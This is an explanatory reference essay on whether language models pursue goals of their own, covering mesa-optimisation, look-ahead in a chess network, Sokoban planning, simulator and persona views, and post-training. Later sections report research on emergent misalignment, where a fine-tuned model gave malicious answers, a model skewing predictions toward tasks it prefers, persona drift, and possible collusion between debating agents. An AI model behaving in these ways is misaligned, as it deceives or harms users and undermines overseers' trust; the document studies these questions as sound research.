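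L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ_t′ ‖s_{t′+1} − Φ s_t′‖²,

where the sum runs over the steps seen so far.

This arguably has all four parts. The options are possible values of Φ, the objective is the squared error, the gradient shows which nearby values are better, and the prediction depends on the result. The evidence is weakest for the represented objective, because in the regression example no number inside the layer equals the error, and the same sum can also be described as an average of earlier answers weighted by similarity.

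Even if it counts as a search, it gives the network no preference about the world. Suppose a prompt lists three past forecasts, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and bank runs followed them 26%, 50% and 74% of the time. A network that fits a line finds 0.2 + 0.6q, with no error. If depositors become calmer and the figures fall to 16%, 40% and 64%, it finds 0.1 + 0.6q, again with no error. The inner objective is equally satisfied in both cases, so it doesn't favour fewer runs or more of them. The search also varies only the line. It never tries out different forecasts to see what depositors would do. (This example is original to this reference.)

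Researchers dispute whether ordinary language models learn from prompts this way. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that even if some weights can carry out gradient descent, pretraining may not find them. The hand-built weights would require some matrices in LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices have far fewer. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples also gives the same result in any order, but LLaMa-7B's answers changed when the researchers reordered eight examples in its prompt. This rules out full-batch gradient descent, but not optimisers that take examples one at a time, because their results can depend on the order. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

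Other researchers keep the idea of optimisation but propose different algorithms. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests kernel gradient descent for classification. Which proposal is right hardly matters for the question of preferences, because all these methods reduce an error on the examples in the prompt.

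### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for such a search in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a separate search program, but the researchers studied only the network, which suggests a move after a single pass over the board.

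The test uses 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In a typical puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook move, which is the third move counting both sides.

To test this, the researchers replaced the network's activations at one square with activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations at the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square altered in the position, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

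A single attention weight, out of about 1.5 million, often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network's choice depends on future moves it represents, at least in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several, so this isn't yet evidence of search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers alternative lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) finds that learned priors can override the look-ahead,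 so a network may find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Whether the network represents an objective is even less certain. It has a separate output that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss, but Jenner and colleagues' experiments don't show that the network ranks lines by that estimate.

The Leela network in the study learned by copying the results of tree searches that an earlier Leela had run. This resembles text prediction, since the correct outputs were already recorded and the network's moves couldn't change them. The main difference is that every training example came from a search for winning moves, whereas ordinary text comes from people with many different aims. A text predictor could plausibly learn the same kind of look-ahead from records of chess games, but it would need to use it only when continuing a game, and to reverse the aim for antichess.

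### Plans in Sokoban

The evidence for comparison is better in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that processes each board several times before it moves. They count the network as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions.

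Probes decoded the network's plans for where to walk and push boxes. These plans grew forwards from boxes and backwards from their destinations, and some routes disappeared after running into an obstacle. Making the network wait five steps before its first move improved the plans. To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations to favour the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route.

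| Route altered | Success, by layer | Success with random directions, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 95%, 90%, 99% | 34%, 30%, 28% |
| A box's | 56%, 73%, 81% | 32%, 31%, 4% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. They found 59 "path channels", each a grid of activations laid out like the board. A high value on a square means the player or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 path channels, to match the number of other channels, cut the share solved by 41.3%.

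When a box has two possible routes, both can be active at first. Each then inhibits the other until only the stronger one is active. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this inhibition, both routes stayed active, which is direct evidence of a comparison between them.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that this settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist. There is good support for the options, the comparison and the choice that depends on it. Taufeeque and colleagues identify the objective with the activations in the path channels. Destinations raise these activations and obstacles lower them, as they would the values in a learned value function. However, the activations don't represent the cost of each step, which was part of the training reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. Part of its apparent preference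 therefore comes from the timing of the calculation, and no stored score represents it.

Sokoban training also differs from text prediction because it rewarded the network for what happened on the board, and each move changed the network's next input. In pretraining on a fixed file, a model's predictions don't change the text it receives next. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce planning in a network without a built-in planner, but they don't show that training on log loss would give the planner a goal outside the text.

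### Why a world model is not a goal

To search for an outcome in the world, a network needs some way of predicting what its options would lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have such a model. Their agents receive a goal and choose actions in an environment that has finitely many states, all visible, and rules that don't change. For every goal with up to n stages, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can see how the agent would act under each goal can then work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

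√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses goals that an agent can meet in either of two ways. For example, suppose the mouse on the ice, which slides as intended with probability 0.75, must make 100 attempts. It must first commit either to sliding as intended more than k times or to doing so k times or fewer. A perfect mouse commits to "more" when k is 74 and to "fewer" when k is 75, which shows that the probability is about 0.75. For an imperfect agent with δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 0.065 for goals with 101 stages and 0.020 for goals with 1,001.

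Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed some goals completely, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) extends the theory to agents that are competent only at some tasks, and bounds the error separately for each transition. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

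The main theorem doesn't imply its converse, that a system with a world model must have goals. A forecaster that wants a bank run and one that wants to prevent it can use the same model of how depositors react, so finding that model in a network doesn't show which outcome the network prefers, if any. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles, which only answer questions, as essentially world models. They also warn that their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

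### What would show an objective about the world

To show that a text predictor has such an objective, an experimenter would have to find all four parts of a search and then connect the objective to something outside the text. The following test, which uses the bank example, is original to this reference. A base model is about to output 0.16, 0.5 or 0.84 as the chance of a bank run. The experimenter looks for activations that represent each candidate number and for a quantity that might be that candidate's score.

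An experimenter could mistake a probability for a preference, since every text predictor ranks possible next tokens by how likely they are. Contrary days, when depositors do the opposite of what they read, help to separate the two. On those days an honest forecast stays at 0.5, while a score for causing runs would be highest for 0.16 instead of 0.84. The experimenter would then raise the score of 0.16, which should make the model print it, and separately change only the model's representation of how depositors react, which should change the scores and, through them, the forecast.

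A model imitating the crank who wants the bank to fail might pass, so the same scoring mechanism would also have to operate in documents by writers with no stake in the bank. Flint's essay suggests another check, which he calls retargetability. In a robot that moves a ball, a tiny change to the right part of its memory can make it move the ball somewhere else. If a predictor has an explicit objective, reversing that objective should turn a model that skilfully promotes bank runs into one that prevents them just as skilfully.

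Some experiments from 2026 have found parts of internal search or represented objectives in language models. Hanna and Ameisen found representations of later words that affect earlier ones, but these represent options for the text rather than outcomes in the world. Arghal and colleagues decoded the position of a goal square from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. This is closer to a represented objective, but their prompt had assigned the goal and the model had been post-trained. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

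Failing to find a search would be weaker evidence than finding one. A network could have memorised that a forecast of 0.84 causes runs on ordinary days and 0.16 causes them on contrary days, and it would then promote runs on both without comparing anything. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives that worry them. The memorised rule would fail if depositors reacted in a new way, whereas a network that searched could work out a new forecast. Whether a network searches internally therefore matters most in situations unlike its training.

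## Whether the predictor or the persona is the agent

A base model continuing the record of a chess game writes both White's and Black's moves. If it searches for good moves, it does so first for one player and then for the opponent. An experimenter who finds goal-directed behaviour in the text still has to decide whether to attribute it to the network or to the player.

### What belongs to the network and what to the character

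*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus, observes that GPT models don't seem to be agents overall but behave in goal-directed ways when given a suitable prompt. Janus therefore calls such a model a simulator and compares it to the laws of physics, which govern both falling rocks and people with plans but have no plans themselves. On this view, the characters in the text can have goals even though the model that generates it has none.

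The blog Astral Codex Ten retells an example from Janus in which a user asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The first time, the model was completing a text in which a poor answer was likely. Janus adds that a model is a simulator only insofar as it is "inner-aligned", which roughly means that it has learned to predict without picking up another aim. The simulator view can't be used to prove that a model meets this condition, because that is a large part of what the tests are meant to find out.

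Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains how characters could arise from prediction. People write documents to achieve things, so a model predicts better if it infers who probably wrote the context and what that person believes and wants. The inferred properties then influence the model's text as a writer's intentions would. Andreas describes this as modelling intentional communication in a "specific, narrow sense". This doesn't imply that the model shares the intentions it represents.

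Murray Shanahan and colleagues described the same behaviour as role play in 2023. Beckmann and Butlin point out in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that this description could be taken to mean there is no individual at all, because the model is too unlike an agent and its characters are too short-lived.

Marks and colleagues keep the simulator picture for pretraining in their persona selection model. They add that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how a commercial assistant behaves. They attribute goals, beliefs and personality to the Assistant, but knowledge and its gaps to the network, much as a character may say that water boils at 50°C because the author thinks so.

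Marks and colleagues describe several views of where an assistant's agency comes from. On the "operating system" view, the network has no agency of its own. On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature, the network has its own purposes and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the "router" view, which lies between these, post-training builds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona speaks. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, which would mislead users even though neither persona lied.

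### One chess record, two levels

The following case is original to this reference. A base model continues a game transcript whose header gives the players' names, their ratings and the rules. The same three tests apply to the player and to the network, but with different variables and samples of text.

| Test | For the player | For the network |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The player's moves and result, with the rules as a mechanism, in one game | Context, predicted probabilities and log score, with the rules as part of the context, in text of every kind |
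| A utility over the board | One player's moves and the result | All the moves the network writes and the result, for both colours and all kinds of player |
| Internal search | Candidate moves and a score for this player | The same activations, and any score that survives a change of colour or rules |

If the header announces antichess, a skilled player starts giving pieces away. If it says that a coin toss will decide the result whatever happens on the board, changing which result the player wants should no longer change the moves. The player's rule for choosing moves adapts to their effect on the result and stops adapting when they have none, so the player passes the test on mechanised graphs. The network fails the test because a new header changes only its input.

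The unseen note from the crank's column can also be used as a test here. Suppose an annotator has written that the arbiter will swap the two players' results, and neither player knows this. A network that only predicts should predict the same moves for White as it would without the note. A network that wanted White to win would have a reason to make White lose on the board.

For the second test, suppose every turn offers two moves, one leading to a win for White and the other to a loss, and each player chooses the one they prefer 90% of the time. White's moves have a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of 0.37 per move towards a White win, out of a possible 0.69. Black's moves also score 0.37, because they are just as predictable from the opposite aim. Across both players' moves, the network chooses the move that helps White exactly half the time, so its MEG towards the result is 0.

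Averaging over contexts doesn't always produce zero. If the target is whether the player to move wins, wins by either colour count in the same direction and the network scores 0.37 again. If one mover in ten is trying to lose, like a parent playing a small child, the score falls to 0.22. It is still positive because most people who play chess want to win. A network with an unconditional preference for the mover would help the parent win too.

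The third test is harder to divide between the levels, because the network does all of the player's computation. Separate machinery for each colour would use more of the network's capacity, so a network that looks ahead might well use one search for both and read from the context which side to favour. It would then represent an objective that changes with every move. It would also need a further step to predict beginners accurately, because they often miss the best move. An experimenter could lower the player's rating in the header from 2700 to 900 and check whether the scores of the candidate moves stay the same while the probabilities shift towards blunders. It would be evidence of the network's own aim if a second score still favoured the same result after the experimenter had changed the colours, the ratings and the rules.

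### When several characters count as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues ask when it makes sense to treat a group's joint actions as those of one agent. They use the comparison of causal models described earlier, with a decision for each member in the detailed model and one merged decision in the coarse model. Matching interventions must give the same results in both:

P(τ(V) after intervention y) = P(V* after intervention ω(y)).

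Here V and V* are the variables of the detailed and coarse models, τ translates values from one to the other, and ω translates interventions. The merged decision must also respond rationally to some utility function, whatever the other mechanisms are.

Two agents can share a goal and still fail to meet this standard. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Two agents who each respond best to the other can get stuck at 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. The pair therefore doesn't count as one agent unless each member assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt.

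Jørgensen and colleagues discuss groups of language-model agents that each have their own prompt, such as debaters who might secretly collude. Their criterion extends, with some difficulty, to characters written by one network. The chess players are an easy case. If the header is changed so that stalemate counts as a win for White, White should aim for stalemate and Black should avoid it. A single agent that controlled both sides and cared about the result would make them cooperate. The players therefore don't form a collective agent with a preference about the result, even though the same weights wrote every move.

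A novel about an underdog at a chess tournament could lead to the opposite conclusion. The champion blunders and the underdog finds the winning reply, so both players' moves help the underdog win. If the prompt says that the publisher wants the champion to win, the underdog should blunder instead. The merged player's moves can then be predicted from a single aim, which belongs to the implied author. Marks and colleagues call something close to this "narrative agency". A network might write a story in which a helpful AI becomes corrupted, even though the character never plans it. Goal agnosticism allows such an aim, but someone who studied only the characters' motives would miss it.

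The theory assumes that each character has its own mechanism, which an experimenter can change while holding the others fixed. But retraining the network to alter White would also alter Black. Changing one character's description in the prompt is only a partial solution, because the new description may still affect the other character. Jørgensen and colleagues say that a later version of the theory should handle mechanisms that are not independent.

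This experiment, which is original to this reference, adapts their coordination game. The network continues a transcript in which two strangers who can't communicate have both chosen 0 for fifty rounds. If it makes both switch to 1 in the same round much more often than real people do, it is treating the pair as one agent.

### Choosing a frame

All these verdicts depend on what the experimenter chose to measure, as Abel and colleagues would expect. They start from a definition of agency that requires a system to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. An observer can check these conditions only after choosing where the boundary runs, which causal variables to use, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes count as adaptation. Together these choices form a reference frame.

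The boundary around a game-playing program could include its random number generator and every layer of its neural network, or only the last few layers. The program's optimal policy can depend on which boundary is chosen. The choice of goal is just as open, because any behavior maximizes some utility function (the triviality problem).

Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and leave the formal definition of a frame to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. White's score of 0.37 and the network's score of 0 are both correct, but they measure different things. An observer should use the frame of one player in one game to predict White's next move, but needs a frame with many contexts to predict what the network will do in somebody else's conversation. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame,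 and it would often be enough to decide.

### Whether a harmless predictor is any comfort

If a persona with access to a bank's systems empties an account, the customer loses the money whether or not the network had a preference about it. porby considers this objection in the *FAQ* and concedes its main point, that a strong predictor will produce a disaster if someone conditions it to produce only disastrous sequences.

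porby's answer is that two systems can do the same thing in one situation and behave very differently elsewhere. A predictor prompted to play superhuman chess will beat a human. So will a machine with unlimited computing power that looks for whatever actions minimise its chance of losing. But the second machine has no reason to confine itself to the board, while the first imitates very strong chess and has no other aim by default. porby argues for this difference without measuring it. porby is also less sure about a predictor trained only on chess moves, because nothing in its training would constrain what it does in other contexts.

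porby argues convincingly that a network without preferences of its own has no reason to pursue a plan across unrelated conversations or to hide its workings from researchers. But this lack of preferences does little to limit harm within a single conversation, where a dangerous persona can appear without anyone asking for it.

In the best-known example, emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared the network's activations before and after such training and found several "misaligned persona" features. The activity of one, a toxic persona feature, could predict whether a model would misbehave. Marks and colleagues note that this feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary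 documents. The fine-tuning seems to have elicited a kind of character the network could already write. Wang et al. restored good behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

### After post-training

Post-training makes the Assistant the default character. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which Christina Lu and colleagues prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from analysts to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The main direction, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis, has characters like teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. Steering base models along this axis made them produce more helpful human characters, so post-training appears to use a distinction that pretraining already created.

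The default persona can change during a conversation. In one long conversation about its own experience, Qwen 3 32B gradually moved away from the assistant end of the axis and began to describe itself as conscious. Limiting how far its activations could move along the axis prevented this.

The Assistant's preferences may also affect the text the model predicts for other people. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the rest of an unfinished message from a user, who was tossing a coin to decide which of two tasks to assign. Heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The lean towards the preferred task held across 50 variants, some with heads and tails swapped. The base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

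For a fair coin, such a forecast has an expected log loss of 3.2 bits once the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, compared with 1 bit for an even forecast (a calculation original to this reference). This kind of bias would count against goal agnosticism, and it appeared only after post-training.

The lean doesn't prove that the network has a preference of its own. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations: the network may have internalised the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or the network may have learned to expect events to go the Assistant's way. One test that could narrow these down, again original to this reference, is to say in the message that the assistant has already finished its task and the coin decides nothing. If the lean disappeared, it would look more like an attempt to get the better task than a general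 expectation that events go the Assistant's way.

Other observations suggest that much of the predictor survives. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and continued the file. Beckmann and Butlin also report that Oscar Gilg and colleagues studied a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. The direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email when the model is the default assistant, but strongly to phishing when it has an "evil" persona. The direction therefore tracks what the current persona likes, as expected if preferences belong to characters.

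Heavier reinforcement learning could change this. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random weights have learned superhuman chess without any human games, so their agency can't have come from imitating characters. Marks and colleagues did not find the persona selection model any worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become less useful.

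### What to count as the individual

Philosophers also disagree about which part of a language model would be the mind, if it has one. Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates and favour the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computation takes place. They reject the model itself, meaning the architecture and weights, because it behaves too differently across conversations to be predicted from one set of beliefs and desires. They also reject individual pieces of hardware, because one conversation can move between servers and each server handles many conversations.

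David Chalmers prefers to identify the conversational partner with a "thread", which continues even if the company switches to another model partway through the conversation. Jonathan Birch thinks a lasting partner is an illusion, because little more than the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next.

Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that attention carries far more information than the transcript does. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the 101st, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. These links can include a plan to end a line with "rabbit". If a different model took over mid-line, it would get the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin take this as a reason to count two minds when the model changes, contrary to Chalmers.

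Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views based on personas. On the first, a mind ends when the persona changes within a conversation. On the second, every appearance of the same persona in the same model belongs to one mind. In a small experiment, they used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to call itself a "ghost in the machine". They changed only the stored activations from the model's own earlier turns, moving them towards the Assistant. The edited model said it was a language model all ten times it was asked who it was. So a persona persists partly because the network attends to its own past activations. Beckmann and Butlin say these results are preliminary. The second view also requires personas to have fairly sharp boundaries, and the evidence for that is incomplete.

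The contexts a test should average over depend on which individual it is testing. A test of the model should average over all conversations, and a test of a persona across conversations should average over only those in which it appears. In the chess example, the virtual instance is the whole transcript with both players, so its score is 0. The players might not count as minds on either persona view, because Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from shallower roles. For example, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed more deeply into the character does not.

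Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reject the idea that language models are autonomous agents. Drawing on theories that tie the mind to a living body, they argue that a language model's activity neither produces the model nor directly affects it. The model doesn't generate its own goals, and it is only partly the source of its interaction with its surroundings. They call it an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks, which can carry out tasks structured by a purpose without having a purpose of its own.

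This case is strong for a frozen network but less clear for the loop of network and text, where each token the network outputs changes its next input. White also fails the condition about goals, since the wish to win comes from the transcript. An ordinary chess program fails that condition too but still wins games, so a system can steer events towards a result without being autonomous in this sense. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that dismissive accounts of language models leave out what these systems can do, and they don't treat their own conclusion as reassurance.
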